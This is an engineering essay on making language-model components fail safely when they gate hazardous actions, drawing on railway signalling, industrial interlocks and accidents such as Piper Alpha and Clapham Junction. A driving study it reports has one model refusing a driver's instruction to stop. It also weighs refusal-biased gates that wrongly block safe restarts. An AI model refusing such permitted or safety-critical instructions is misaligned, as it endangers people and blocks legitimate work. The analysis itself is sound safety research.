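# Safe failure behaviour of language-model components in safety-critical systems

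## Gates, safe states and free-text output

Fail-safe design arranges equipment so that its faults leave it in a harmless condition. *Fail-Safe Design of Process Control Loops* (2006), a guide from Los Alamos National Laboratory, defines a fail-safe unit as one that reaches a safe state, and stays safe, when a component loses the energy that activates it. A language model, a program that continues text, can lose power or connection like any other component, but it can also return a false sentence while running normally. A design that guards only against loss of energy does not protect against false output.

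The difference matters most when the model is at a gate, a point in a system where a hazardous action goes ahead only if a permission arrives. One kind of gate is an interlock, a mechanism or rule that makes an action impossible until stated conditions hold. For example, the guard on a press keeps the motor off until the door shuts.

### Gates, alarms and advisers

Unlike a gate, an alarm only reports a condition, and the process continues unless somebody acts. If the alarm fails, the danger continues without warning, whereas a properly designed gate blocks the action when it fails. *Reliability of Safety Systems*, Rausand's lecture slides on functional safety, lists alarms with a defined operator response as one layer of protection and safety-instrumented systems, which sense a deviation and act on it themselves, as another.

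An adviser gives a recommendation to a person, who decides. The same message, "the pump is ready", is advice when it appears on an operator's screen and a gate's permission when a program forwards it to the motor starter. If an operator gets into the habit of approving every recommendation without looking, the adviser effectively becomes a gate.

Current practice limits language models to advisory roles. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies, concludes that such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, the computers that run physical plant. It cites their doubtful reliability and their tendency to give plausible but false answers. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*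 (2026), a review of models in heating, ventilation and cooling, found no paper in which a model commanded safety-critical equipment on its own. It also found that current prototypes lack the safety layers this would require, such as hardcoded fallback controllers and independent sensor watchdogs.

Robotics research has gone further. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes a gate that authorizes or defers a command using a model's list of the hazards in it. Anyone who builds a similar gate for a plant is going against official advice and has to show that a wrong reply from the model cannot cause harm by itself.

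### The pump

Suppose maintenance staff have isolated a pump in a process plant by switching off its power, shutting its valves and fitting locks. An operator enters a restart request. A program collects the shift logs and the open work permits (forms that authorize a job on a piece of equipment and stay open until someone signs the job off), passes them to the model and asks whether the pump may restart. The reply should contain one of three verdicts: GRANT, WITHHOLD or DEFER, where DEFER means that a person should decide. The program then either sends a permission signal to the motor starter or does not. A fault can arise in the text verdict, in the permission signal, or in the step between them.

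The destruction of the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea on 6 July 1988 killed 167 people. *Gas Condensate Reinjection Pump Leak* (Marsh, 2023) gives the most probable cause as a restart of this kind, the mistaken start of a pump under maintenance. Crews had isolated condensate pump A for work on its drive coupling. The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha* reports that, under a separate permit, they had also removed its relief valve and almost certainly fitted a blind flange, a plain metal cover, in its place. At about 21.45 pump B tripped and would not restart. Rising liquid in the separation system would eventually have shut down the whole platform. The night shift knew that pump A was out of service but believed that work on it had not begun. The Loss Prevention Bulletin (2018) confirms that the general overhaul had not started, but crews had already removed the relief valve.

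On Piper Alpha, the shift handover covered the pump work but not the valve work. According to CCPS's *Remembering Piper Alpha* (2013), a bulletin from a chemical engineers' safety centre, neither the control-room log nor the maintenance log mentioned the valve. A model serving as the gate that night, given those logs, would have been missing the same information as the operators.

The figures in this example are assumed for easy arithmetic, not measured from an actual model. The plant makes 10,000 restart requests a year, of which 200 are unsafe. The model grants 1% of the unsafe requests and denies 3% of the safe ones. The example excludes deferrals and broken replies.

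| Requests per year (assumed) | Model grants | Model withholds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 9,506 | 294 | 9,800 |
| Unsafe | 2 | 198 | 200 |
| Total | 9,508 | 492 | 10,000 |

Two wrong grants a year is an average. If the errors are independent, the chance of a year without any is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13%. Of the 492 refusals, 294 (about 60%) are mistaken, although the model is right about 97% of safe requests. Safe requests outnumber unsafe ones by 49 to 1, so the small error rate on safe requests produces more refusals than the high success rate on unsafe ones. CISA advises operators to compare false positives with the base rate of true positives for this sort of reason. A crew that finds most refusals mistaken may well start looking for ways to bypass the gate.

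### Safe states and the four classes of failure

Rausand takes his definition of a safe state from IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety: the state of the equipment when safety is achieved. The pump's safe state is an easy example because, once the pump is isolated, nothing has to keep working for it to stay harmless. Some safe states last only under continuous control. A ship that uses thrusters to hold its position beside a platform, for example, is safe only while the thrusters run. Keeping equipment in a safe state can also stop production, as it probably would have across Piper Alpha if pump A had been left alone.

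Railway engineers call a dangerous failure a wrong-side failure. The entry *wrong-side failure* (2017) in Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers signalling equipment that fails in a way that restricts traffic less than it should. Network Rail, which owns Britain's main rail network, defines the term more plainly as something that fails in an unsafe condition. The pump's gate has a wrong-side failure when it permits an unsafe request, and a right-side failure when its failure leads to the safe state.

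Definitions of right-side failure differ in strictness. Electropedia's *right-side failure* (2017) requires that the failure cannot result in any hazard to traffic, whereas the EU Agency for Railways' *Right side failure* (2023) requires only that the signalling system's normal level of protection does not drop. The second definition suits the pump better. A false stop, in which the gate refuses a safe request, leaves the pump isolated and the protection intact, but nobody could guarantee that a frustrated crew will never do something hazardous as a result.

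Functional safety also classifies failures by whether they are detected, which gives four classes. Suppose the relief valve has been removed and the model returns GRANT. If the program checks a separate valve register, finds that the valve is missing and blocks the restart, the failure is *dangerous detected*. If the register doesn't record the removal either, the program permits the restart just as it would with the valve in place, and the failure is *dangerous undetected*.

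Now suppose the work is finished and the pump is fit to run. If the model's reply never arrives, a timer runs out and the program logs a fault, so the failure is *safe detected*. If the model mistakes a closed permit for an open one and returns WITHHOLD, the failure is *safe undetected*, because the operator sees an ordinary refusal. Schneider Electric's *Functional Safety Terminology* reproduces later wording of the standard that describes a safe failure as one that makes the safety function operate spuriously, or makes that more likely, which closely fits a false stop.

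The classes also yield a measure. Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that the built-in checks detect:

DC = λ_DD / (λ_DD + λ_DU)

Here λ_DD and λ_DU are the rates of dangerous detected and dangerous undetected failures. If the model makes two wrong grants a year at the gate and nothing catches them, coverage of wrong grants is 0%. A check that catches one of the two raises coverage to 50%. Catching a thousand garbled replies to safe requests does not change coverage, because those failures are not dangerous.

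These terms do not fit text exactly. IEC (1997), a draft of the standard's volume of definitions, defines "detected" and "undetected" in relation to hardware. It also separates random hardware failures from systematic failures, which come from errors in specification, design or software. Engineers can predict the rate of random hardware failures with reasonable accuracy, but not the rate of systematic ones. A model's wrong verdicts are systematic failures even when they look random, so a model's 1% error rate is a much weaker basis for predicting failures than a relay's failure rate.

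### What "fail open" means

The phrase "fail open" has at least three meanings, two of them opposite. For a valve, it describes a position. In LANL's example of a heat exchanger where high temperature is the danger, a steam valve should fail closed and a refrigerant valve should fail open. In an electrical circuit, "open" means no current flows, so a motor stops when its control circuit opens.

Programmers use "failing open" in yet another sense. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses, applies the term to a design that, when an error occurs, falls back to a less secure state, such as the most permissive access rule. MITRE attributes such designs to a wish to keep things working and save on administration and support. A software gate that fails open therefore lets the pump start, whereas an open circuit stops it.

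From here on, *fail open* and *fail closed* are used in the software sense. A gate fails open if it gives permission when it malfunctions, and fails closed if it withholds permission. Failing closed is safe for this pump because isolation is its safe state. If the pump supplied the only cooling water to a hot vessel, withholding the restart could itself be the hazard. For this reason, LANL has designers first determine the safe direction from a hazard analysis.

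### How a model produces its reply

A model builds a reply one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in that vocabulary, given the prompt and the reply so far. The software that runs the model picks one token, appends it and repeats the step. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the steps:

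p(reply | prompt) = p(t₁ | prompt) × p(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × p(t₃ | prompt, t₁, t₂) × …

The model usually picks each token by a weighted random draw, called sampling. CISA notes that engineers usually build in this randomness so that the same input does not always produce the same response. Generation ends when the model draws a special stop token or the reply reaches a length limit.

The effect of turning sampling off depends on where the assumed 1% error comes from. If the model puts a probability of 0.01 on GRANT and 0.99 on WITHHOLD for every unsafe request, any of the 200 could go wrong on a given day, and always taking the most likely token would remove the error. But the same 1% could come from two requests on which the logs omit a removed valve and the model puts nearly all its probability on GRANT. Taking the most likely token would then give the wrong verdict on both requests every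 time. Turning sampling off therefore makes a gate more repeatable, but not necessarily more accurate.

The calling program receives a string and some metadata, which typically includes the reason generation ended, the token count, the model name, and an error code if the call failed. None of the metadata describes the state of the pump.

A relay contact is either open or closed. IEC classes a set of limit switches that cut power to a motor, perhaps through relays, as a low-complexity system. Each part has well-defined failure modes, and engineers can work out completely how the system behaves under fault. They can't do the same for free-text output. With a vocabulary of, say, 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of just twenty tokens, and without a length limit the number of possible sequences is unlimited. The program that reads the output may receive "GRANT", "Grant.", "GRANT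 once the valve permit is closed", "I would not GRANT this", or three paragraphs with no verdict in them. For each of these, and for every string that nobody thought of, it has to either send a permission or withhold it.

### Faults of form, timing and content

A *fault of form* is a defect in the structure or completeness of the reply, regardless of its meaning: no verdict, two verdicts, a missing field, or a sentence that breaks off. A program can detect many such faults without any built-in knowledge of pumps, but the text alone is not always enough. For example, if the length limit cuts off "GRANT only after the relief valve is back" after the first word, the remaining "GRANT" is a well-formed verdict, and only the metadata shows that the model had not finished.

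*Timing faults* include replies that are late, missing or out of date. A timer detects late and missing replies, but a reply that arrives on time can still become out of date if the plant changes after the model has answered. *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion* (2026) addresses this problem for excavators that follow a model's plan. An excavator can continue with a mechanically feasible dump after the operator has closed the dump site. For the pump, the equivalent is a GRANT that was correct at noon but became out of date at 12:10, when a fitter removed the valve.

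A *fault of content* is a complete, timely, well-formed reply with the wrong verdict. Instruments had similar faults long before language models. A LANL guide describes a temperature loop in which a strong signal indicates high temperature. If the signal partly fails, the controller responds to the weak reading as if the process were cold and adds heat, while the high-temperature alarm stays silent. A low-signal detector catches an abrupt loss but misses a gradual one, so the guide recommends a second alarm circuit wired directly to the sensor.

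Content faults in a model's output need the same kind of outside reference, which rules that work only on that output cannot supply. The robot gate in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* defers if the model marks an unknown as critical or flags a critical hazard as uncertain. If no rule fires, the gate authorizes by default, and a hazard that the model never lists cannot trigger a rule.

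## How railway signalling and industrial interlocks fail safe

A train may enter the next section of track only when the signal is clear. Signal engineers have worked for about 150 years to make signals default to stop when equipment fails, and designers of industrial interlocks use many of the same methods. Each device relies on a physical effect, such as gravity or the force of a spring, to make a safe failure much more likely than a dangerous one.

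### Circuits that have to stay live

A track circuit detects trains with a small current in the rails. A battery or other supply feeds the two rails at one end of a section, and the coil of a relay (an electrically operated switch) connects them at the other end. While the section is empty, current flows along one rail, through the coil and back along the other. This current keeps the relay's contacts closed, which indicates that the section is clear. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the rails and give the current an easier path. The coil loses its current, the contacts open and the signal turns red.

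A dead battery, a severed wire or a broken rail cuts off current to the track circuit's relay coil, just as a train does, so the circuit shows "occupied" in each case. The circuit can't distinguish a broken rail from a train, but traffic should stop for either.

The American engineer William Robinson's first signals, in the early 1870s, used an open circuit, in which an empty track needed no current, so a broken wire looked the same as an empty track. In 1872 he replaced it with a closed circuit, in which "clear" needed a current, so a broken wire showed the track as occupied. *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), a report by the US transport accident investigator, the NTSB, includes the same idea as the closed-loop principle, which it defines as a requirement to verify every condition for a permissive state before that state begins or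 continues.

The weak point of a track circuit is the contact between wheel and rail. Rust, leaves or sand can insulate the wheels from the rails, and the current then flows through the relay coil as if no train were there. Sand did this at Cowan in New South Wales in 1990, and a second train ran into the back of the first.

*Investigation into the Clapham Junction Railway Accident* (Hidden, 1989) describes relays with glass sides that let staff see the contacts. Current in the coil holds the front contacts closed by magnetism, and when it stops, gravity makes them "physically drop away". Makers also choose contact materials, such as carbon against silver, that are unlikely to weld after a lightning strike. An obstruction can still hold the contacts up, as happened when one relay's plastic case warped in the heat and when a washer slipped in another.

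Industrial plants use the same logic in de-energise-to-trip circuits. For example, an electromagnet may hold a fuel valve open against a spring, with its current passing through an emergency-stop button, a pressure switch and a guard switch in series. If any one of them opens, the electromagnet releases the valve, and the energy already stored in the spring moves it to its safe, closed position. A blown fuse or a severed cable has the same effect.

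In a de-energise-to-trip system, a loose terminal can stop production unnecessarily. Where a false trip is dangerous, as in a system that floods a room with fire-extinguishing gas, designers may use energise-to-trip circuits instead. The wiring in these circuits needs continuous monitoring, because a cut cable would otherwise disable the protection unnoticed.

### Double switching and route proving

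Where current in a circuit signals permission, stray current can give a false permission. If a contact interrupts only the positive wire to a relay, one stray connection from the positive supply to the relay side of that contact can keep the relay energised. Double switching interrupts both the positive and the negative wire, so two stray connections are needed to complete the circuit. Because this requires more wires, contacts and testing, railways use it selectively. It also protects much less if one careless job can leave both stray connections behind.

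A railway interlocking clears a signal at a junction only after several conditions are met. When a signaller requests a route, the interlocking first checks that no conflicting route is set. It then moves the points (the movable rails that direct a train) and clears the signal once detectors confirm that the points are in the right position. The points stay locked until the train has passed, or until the signaller has withdrawn the signal and enough time has gone by for an approaching train to stop.

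In the oldest interlockings, the levers connect to a grid of steel bars that block any conflicting lever from moving. Relay interlockings get the same result with contacts wired in series, and modern ones with software. In all of them, proof of the position of a set of points should come from the points themselves, because a command to move them is not evidence that they moved. Likewise, a log entry saying that a fitter has replaced a pump's relief valve is weaker evidence than a switch that closes only when the valve is in place.

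### The dead-man's handle and the watchdog timer

A dead-man's handle is a handle or pedal that the driver must hold against a spring to keep the train moving. If the driver lets go, the spring returns it and the brakes come on. An unconscious driver usually stops pushing, but a slumped body can still hold a pedal down, so some trains also require the driver to respond to a prompt at intervals.

British trains at the time of the Clapham accident had a related device, the Automatic Warning System. Hidden explains that a horn sounded in the cab before any signal that was not green, and the brakes came on unless the driver cancelled the warning. Cancelling it did not prove that the driver had understood the signal.

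A watchdog timer applies the idea to a computer. The program has to keep resetting the timer before it counts down to zero. If the program freezes, the count runs out and the watchdog restarts the computer or cuts its output. The timer needs its own clock because a shared one could stop along with the program. A simple watchdog won't trip if the program is stuck in a loop that includes the reset instruction. Some designs also trip when the reset comes too early, which catches some of these loops. Neither type checks whether the program's answers are correct.

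### Three routes to fail-safety in EN 50129

EN 50129 is the European standard for safety-related electronic systems in railway signalling. According to iTeh's *EN 50129:2026* (2026), the 2026 edition also stresses cybersecurity. The standard recognises three routes to fail-safety, and *System Design Approach*, a guide from the chip maker Microchip, explains them with examples.

*Inherent fail-safety* means that a single component performs the function and none of its credible failure modes is hazardous. Microchip's examples include a transformer that isolates two circuits. Its insulation depends on the barrier material and the distance between the coils, which stay constant over its working life. The same reasoning applies to the gravity relay. Someone has to list the credible failure modes and justify leaving out the others.

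That list is harder to write for more complex components. According to a note in IEC 61508 quoted by Microchip, present knowledge does not give enough confidence in a single integrated circuit for SIL 4, the highest of the standard's four safety integrity levels. Railway computers therefore usually need one of the other two routes.

*Composite fail-safety* requires at least two independent items to perform the function, and a permissive decision takes effect only if they agree. In the smallest version, called two-out-of-two, the output is permissive only when both decisions are:

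permission = decision₁ AND decision₂

In composite fail-safety, if one item wrongly permits an output, the other blocks it almost at once. If the fault persists, the healthy item disconnects the output permanently. The arrangement fails if both items make the same mistake. *CLC/TR 50506-2:2009*, a guide from the European electrical standards body CENELEC, includes an example with identical chips. Each chip can protect against a random breakdown in the other, but both share any error in their design.

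*Reactive fail-safety* lets one item perform the function while an independent second item watches it and forces the system into the safe state if it finds a hazardous fault. The output can be wrongly permissive for a short time, so the design has to satisfy

detection time + shutdown time < process safety time

where the process safety time is how long the fault can last before it causes harm. Microchip notes that the monitor can often be less powerful than the item it watches, because it may take most of this time to react.

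Suppose the pump's second check needs 20 seconds to find the missing relief valve, and stopping the motor takes another 5. If dangerous pressure builds up within 10 seconds of a start, the motor stops 15 seconds too late. If the program instead withholds permission to start until the second check has finished, it follows the composite route rather than the reactive one. This delays the start by 20 seconds, which is worthwhile when the restart isn't urgent.

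### Sending a permission over an untrusted network

The permission still has to reach the equipment, often over a network not designed for safety. Engineers call such a network a *black channel* because they assume nothing about how it works inside. Under EN 50159, the companion standard for safety-related communication, the sender adds protective data to each message and the receiver checks it. A message that fails any check counts as no permission. The network switches and cables in between therefore need no safety approval of their own.

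The standard lists seven threats. Here they are applied to messages between the program and the pump's motor starter:

| Threat | Example at the pump | Main defences |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Yesterday's permission arrives again | Sequence number, time stamp |
| Loss | A message withdrawing permission never arrives | Sequence number, with a time-out for silence |
| Insertion | Pump A receives a permission meant for pump B | Sender and receiver identifiers, sequence number |
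| Reordering | A permission arrives after the later message that withdrew it | Sequence number, time stamp |
| Corruption | Interference changes "withhold" into "permit" | Safety code |
| Delay | A permission sent at noon arrives at 12:10 | Time stamp, time-out |
| Masquerade | An intruder sends a forged permission | Cryptographic authentication |

A safety code is a number that the sender calculates from the message and the receiver calculates again. If interference scrambles a message at random, a 32-bit code still has a 1 in 2³² chance of matching, or about 1 in 4.3 billion. An intruder who knows the formula can calculate a matching code, so protecting against masquerade requires a secret key.

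If a message granting permission is lost, the pump stays isolated and no harm results. Losing a message that withdraws permission is dangerous because the old permission stays in force, and a sequence number reveals the loss only when another message arrives. Designers usually make permissions expire unless the sender renews them, so that the system goes to its safe state when messages stop.

### Clapham Junction, 1988

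At about 8:10 a.m. on 12 December 1988, a crowded commuter train from Poole ran into the back of a stationary train in a cutting near Clapham Junction in London, then struck a third, empty train. The accident killed 35 people and injured nearly 500, 69 of them seriously. Signal WF138, which should have stopped the Poole train, had been in service for about two weeks.

Hidden traced the failure to one old wire in the relay room. The old circuit ran directly from a relay to a fuse. The new one had to pass through an additional relay, TRR DL, which would drop and break the circuit when a train entered the section beyond the signal. On 27 November a technician installed the new wiring. He should have disconnected the old wire at both ends, but he left it attached at the fuse and left the other end bare and loose beside the relay. After further work in the room on 11 December, the bare end was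 touching its old terminal. Current could now bypass TRR DL and reach the signal, a fault engineers call a false feed.

The track circuit and the new relay, TRR DL, both worked. When engineers looked through the relay's glass later that morning, they saw that it had lost its current, which meant the equipment had detected the stationary train. The signal still showed yellow. A supervisor then found a stray wire touching a terminal, and each time he pushed it away, the voltage to the signal disappeared. The circuit interrupted only one side of the supply, so a single stray wire was enough to defeat it.

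Testing after the installation did not find the wire either. Almost thirty years later, *Collision at London Waterloo* (2018), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), found similarities between the causes of a collision during signalling work at Waterloo and those of the Clapham accident. RAIB feared that the industry was forgetting some of Hidden's lessons.

### Fort Totten, 2009

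On 22 June 2009 a Washington Metro train ran into the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station. Nine people died, including the operator of the moving train, and emergency services took 52 people to hospital.

The Metro's track circuits used a coded audio-frequency signal instead of a steady current. A transmitter fed the signal into the rails, and a receiver module checked its strength and code. If both were right, the module energised a relay to indicate that the track was vacant. A train's wheels diverted the signal away from the receiver, so the relay should have lost power.

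The NTSB found that the transmitter's power transistors were also producing short bursts of unwanted oscillation. These bursts reached the receiver through the metal equipment rack instead of the rails, so no train could divert them. They were in step with the coded signal because the transmitter produced them only while sending. The receiver accepted them as valid and energised the relay while a train stood on the track. The NTSB tested 15 safety-critical relays after the accident, and all met their specifications.

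The fault had been there for five days. On 17 June a crew had replaced a trackside component and raised the transmitter's power from 30% to 55%, still within its design limits, and from then on the circuit failed to detect almost every train. Most trains had enough speed to roll into the next circuit, which detected them. The train that was struck had been moving slowly in traffic. When the system could no longer detect it, the train received a command of 0 mph and stopped with its full length inside the faulty section. The train behind then received a command of 55 mph.

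The control centre's software raised an alarm when a track circuit failed to detect a train, but it produced about 3,000 of these alarms a week, plus 5,000 for circuits that falsely showed a train. The alarms cleared automatically, and the NTSB concluded that controllers could not have been expected to notice the danger. The part of the system that calculated speed commands did not use past track occupancy, so if the system stopped detecting a train between stations, the next command did not take the loss into account. The NTSB recommended comparing occupancy data in real time to catch such losses.

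The investigators also criticised the analysis behind the design. Fail-safe design requires the designer to foresee every catastrophic failure mode, but a 1980 study for the Metro had not examined failures inside the track circuits. When staff later tested 1,482 track circuits, they found 82 with the same type of oscillation in both transmitter and receiver. In eight of these, the oscillation was strong enough to need correction.

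### Which principles carry over to a language model

A relay is inherently fail-safe because its contacts fall when the current stops, and engineers know that direction before installing the relay. A language model has no known physical bias of this kind. GRANT and WITHHOLD are both sequences of tokens, and nothing in the computation makes a mistaken reply more likely to be WITHHOLD. A missing log entry or a misread permit number can just as well produce a GRANT.

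Designers can bias the model toward refusal, for example by instructing it to withhold permission whenever the records are incomplete. Suppose this cuts wrong grants in the pump example from two a year to one, but raises the share of safe requests refused from 3% to 10%. False stops then rise from 294 to 980 a year. That may be worthwhile, but the bias is only a tendency observed on the tested requests. An unusual shift log could reverse it, whereas the gravity that railway signalling relies on acts in the same direction whatever train arrives.

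Relays can also fail on the wrong side, as the warped case and the slipped washer did, but engineers could inspect those relays, identify the cause and change the part. A relay has a fairly short list of credible failures. Nobody can write such a list for a model that accepts free text, and under the standards, it is already doubtful that anyone can write a complete one for a single integrated circuit. Railways nevertheless use computers by relying on the equipment around them, and a model needs at least the same treatment.

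So the surrounding program and hardware have to make the system fail in the safe direction. The motor starter should close only while it receives a live permission signal, and the program should send that signal only when it has a valid GRANT and every other condition holds. WITHHOLD, DEFER, an unreadable reply and a crash then all result in no signal. A program that starts the pump unless it finds the word WITHHOLD repeats the flaw in Robinson's open circuit. The robot gate that authorizes commands by default has a similar weakness.

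Clapham also shows that even a perfect check is useless if a permission can reach the equipment by another route. In software, the equivalent of the old wire might be a test script or a retired version of the program that can still send commands to the motor starter. Whoever installs the gate has to find and remove any such routes, then confirm that the pump will not start without the gate's permission.

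Watchdogs and time-outs also work well when a language model stops responding or responds late, but they can't detect a wrong verdict that arrives on time. Composite and reactive fail-safety can, provided that the second item has some way to identify the model's errors. A second copy of the same model, given the same logs, would often repeat the error.

Message protection also carries over, but it shows only that a reply arrived intact, not that it is right. Suppose the logs omit the removed relief valve and the model returns GRANT. The program adds a sequence number, a time stamp and a safety code, the motor starter correctly verifies all three, and the pump starts. The safety code depends only on the contents of the message, so it can reveal that a letter was changed in transit but not that the valve is missing. The receiver at Fort Totten had the same limitation because it tested a signal's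 strength and code but not whether the signal had come through the rails. A position switch on the relief valve, wired in series with the permission like the detector on a set of points, would keep the pump off whatever the model replied.

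## Deciding what the model may permit or stop

The harm a wrong verdict can do depends mostly on what the surrounding system lets the model control. A designer should therefore decide this before choosing a model or writing its prompt.

Suppose a plant already has an interlock that blocks a pump's motor starter while a register shows an open work permit for that pump. The register can miss work on the pump that someone filed under other equipment, so the plant is considering adding a model that also reads the shift logs.

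### Four roles at the pump

The model could advise the operator, stop a restart without being able to permit one, permit a restart on its own, or start a protective action such as tripping a running pump.

| Role | Model misses the removed valve | Model objects when all is well | Model is dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Operator may try to start the pump; the interlock still decides | Operator may delay the restart | Operator works as before |
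| Stop only, in series with the interlock | The interlock alone decides | Pump stays isolated | Pump stays isolated, or the interlock alone decides |
| Sole power to permit | Pump starts | Pump stays isolated | Pump stays isolated if the program fails closed |
| Starting a protective action | Pump keeps running unless another trip acts | Pump stops needlessly | Pump loses this protection unless silence also trips it |

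An advisory model does least harm when an independent system can step in if the operator fails to act. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, designed a system like this for ships taking on compressed hydrogen. Their system is not a language model. Neural networks estimate the rate of a leak from early sensor readings, and a statistical model forecasts where the gas will spread. Operators see the forecast with its margin of error and can act before the gas becomes dangerous. If hydrogen reaches the lowest concentration that can burn, about 4% in air, a conventional controller shuts the transfer down automatically. A bad forecast might lead the operators to wait too long, but it can't prevent the shutdown. The researchers tested the forecasts on experimental data from an open-ended channel, not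 in a ship.

With a stop-only model, the designer has to choose what happens when the model is unavailable. The stricter choice is to keep the pump isolated. If the model is unavailable for 1% of the year's 10,000 requests, this refuses another 98 safe restarts. The alternative is to rely on the interlock alone, which returns the plant to the protection it had before the model was added. That is defensible only if the protection was adequate and still works.

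If the model alone can permit a start, any wrong GRANT starts the pump, which on the assumed figures happens twice a year. A plant can end up with this arrangement by accident, for example if operators complain that the register is out of date and someone lets a GRANT override the interlock. The pump then starts if either the interlock or the model allows it, so an error in either can cause a wrong start.

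A pump that needs the model's permission to run stays isolated if the model stops responding, but a pump that relies on the model to trip it keeps running. The designer can prevent this by making the model regularly renew an "all is well" signal and tripping the pump when the signal stops, as in a de-energise-to-trip circuit. However, if the model's service then fails 20 times a year while the pump is running, the pump trips unnecessarily 20 times. CISA urges caution with any AI that directly influences control, because problems can grow before operators notice them.

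### When a stop-only model reduces safety

A common argument for the stop-only role is that it cannot make the plant less safe. As logic, this is correct. The condition for a restart is

permission = interlock AND model

so every request that passes the combined gate would also have passed the interlock alone. The model can be badly wrong, or even under an attacker's control, and still not create a wrong permission that the interlock would have refused. The argument does require that the model cannot change what the interlock reads. If the plant also uses the model to update the permit register from the shift logs, a misread log can clear the interlock and produce a GRANT at the same time.

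The logic also treats the other checks as fixed, but people carry out many of them and may check less carefully once the model is installed. Leaving the register aside, suppose that without the model, a supervisor inspects the pump before each restart and misses one of the 200 unsafe requests a year. With the model in series, a wrong start requires both to miss the same request, so there can be at most one a year. But if the supervisor starts signing without looking because the model has already checked, the model's two wrong grants a year both reach the pump, and the plant has twice as many wrong starts as it had before installing the model.

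How far the inspections can decline before the plant is worse off depends on whether the supervisor and the model miss the same unsafe requests. If their errors are independent, the supervisor could overlook 100 of the 200 unsafe requests and the expected number of wrong starts would still be one a year (100 × 0.01). If both rely on the same incomplete log, one more request overlooked by the supervisor may be enough to bring the number of wrong starts to two.

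CISA warns that operators in industrial plants who depend on AI in this way can miss safety information because the AI missed it, and can lose the skill to run equipment without AI. It recommends training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature or voltage readings. At the pump, the program could also hide the model's verdict until the supervisor has recorded the inspection result. The plant could then track whether the supervisor finds problems less often over the years.

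The stop-only argument also assumes that stopping is harmless. On the assumed figures, the model prevents about 0.99 wrong starts a year and refuses 294 safe restarts. It reduces total harm only if a wrong start is, on average, at least 297 times as harmful as a false stop. That is easy to believe for a spare pump that can wait until morning, but much less certain for one that supplies a reactor's only cooling water.

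### Cases with no safe default

For some decisions, neither answer is safe. If a model sorts emergency calls, treating an unclear call as minor may leave someone to die, but sending an ambulance to every unclear call takes ambulances away from other patients. A model that checks urgent medication can cause a death by releasing the wrong dose or by delaying the right one. On a motorway, a car that brakes whenever its software is uncertain may cause a crash.

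Driving also leaves little time to decide. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models in Talk2Drive, an open-source program that turns a driver's spoken request into commands for the vehicle. Each model received the same 30 commands, ten each for highway driving, intersections and parking. Some models replied in under 0.1 seconds, but some that do better on other tasks took many seconds. A car at 108 km/h travels 150 metres during a five-second wait.

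One of the models also refused an instruction to stop. This is a wrong-side failure because it would leave the car moving, whereas a refusal at the pump leaves the machine isolated. The test shows that such failures can happen even in good conditions, but the researchers did not try to measure how often they would happen in daily driving.

Where no default is safe, the designer can hand the decision to a person, fall back to a simpler rule, or keep a few emergency actions available without the model. Handing over works when the person has the time, information and practice to decide. A call handler who is already talking to the caller can take over at once, but a driver who has been reading cannot. Handing over also requires enough staff. If an ambulance service cuts its staff because the model sorts most calls, too few people will remain to handle all the calls during an outage.

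A simpler rule can act faster than a person. CISA recommends being able to return a process to conventional automation or manual control, with thresholds for switching when the AI performs too poorly. For emergency calls, a rule might send an ambulance whenever the caller reports that someone is not breathing. For medication, a rule could set a maximum dose by body weight. In a car, a conventional controller could keep to the lane and slow down gradually. These rules will handle unusual cases worse than a good model would, but staff can test them in advance. They also have to run on equipment that keeps working when the model fails.

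Pre-authorised actions suit situations where a few responses are nearly always better than waiting. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a failure policy for robots that take plans from a language model. Ordinary actions fail closed, meaning they are rejected if the authorisation has expired, a field is missing, information about the robot's state is out of date or the checking program has an error. A separate policy allows a small set of emergency actions, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position or asking for human help. Each emergency action is allowed only under narrow conditions, since even stopping can be dangerous if the robot is blocking a fire exit.

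Similarly, a hospital could let nurses take drugs on a short emergency list from a locked cabinet without the model's approval and record the reason afterwards. The list has to stay short because the model cannot block access to any drug on it, and busy staff may start to call routine cases emergencies.

Chepuri and Srivastava also warn against a fallback in which the robot's controller carries out the model's raw plan when the checking program crashes. They require every command to pass through the checking program before it reaches the motors. An emergency policy should allow only its own few actions.

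### What standards, guidance and law allow

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 defines a safety function as one "intended to achieve or maintain a safe state" for the equipment with respect to a specific hazardous event. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2023) reproduces this definition. A gate that keeps the pump isolated while its relief valve is missing fits the definition. If the model alone can permit the pump's isolation to be lifted, it is part of the safety function, even if the supplier or plant calls it an assistant.

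The 2010 edition does not mention language models, but its part on software advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at safety integrity level 2 and above. Fault correction is a narrower use than a gate, so this advice doesn't settle whether a language model can serve as one. The standard's evidence requirements for any software in a safety function are harder for a language model to meet. They include a specification that testers can check the software against.

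ISO/IEC explain why that evidence is hard to produce for systems that learn from data. Engineers can show that a model is complete enough for safety work if they understand the physical relationship behind it. Often they lack that understanding, and the model is only as good as its training examples. Training can also bias the model toward common cases and away from rare ones that do occur. This matters for the pump because unsafe requests are rare, making up only 2% of the assumed requests.

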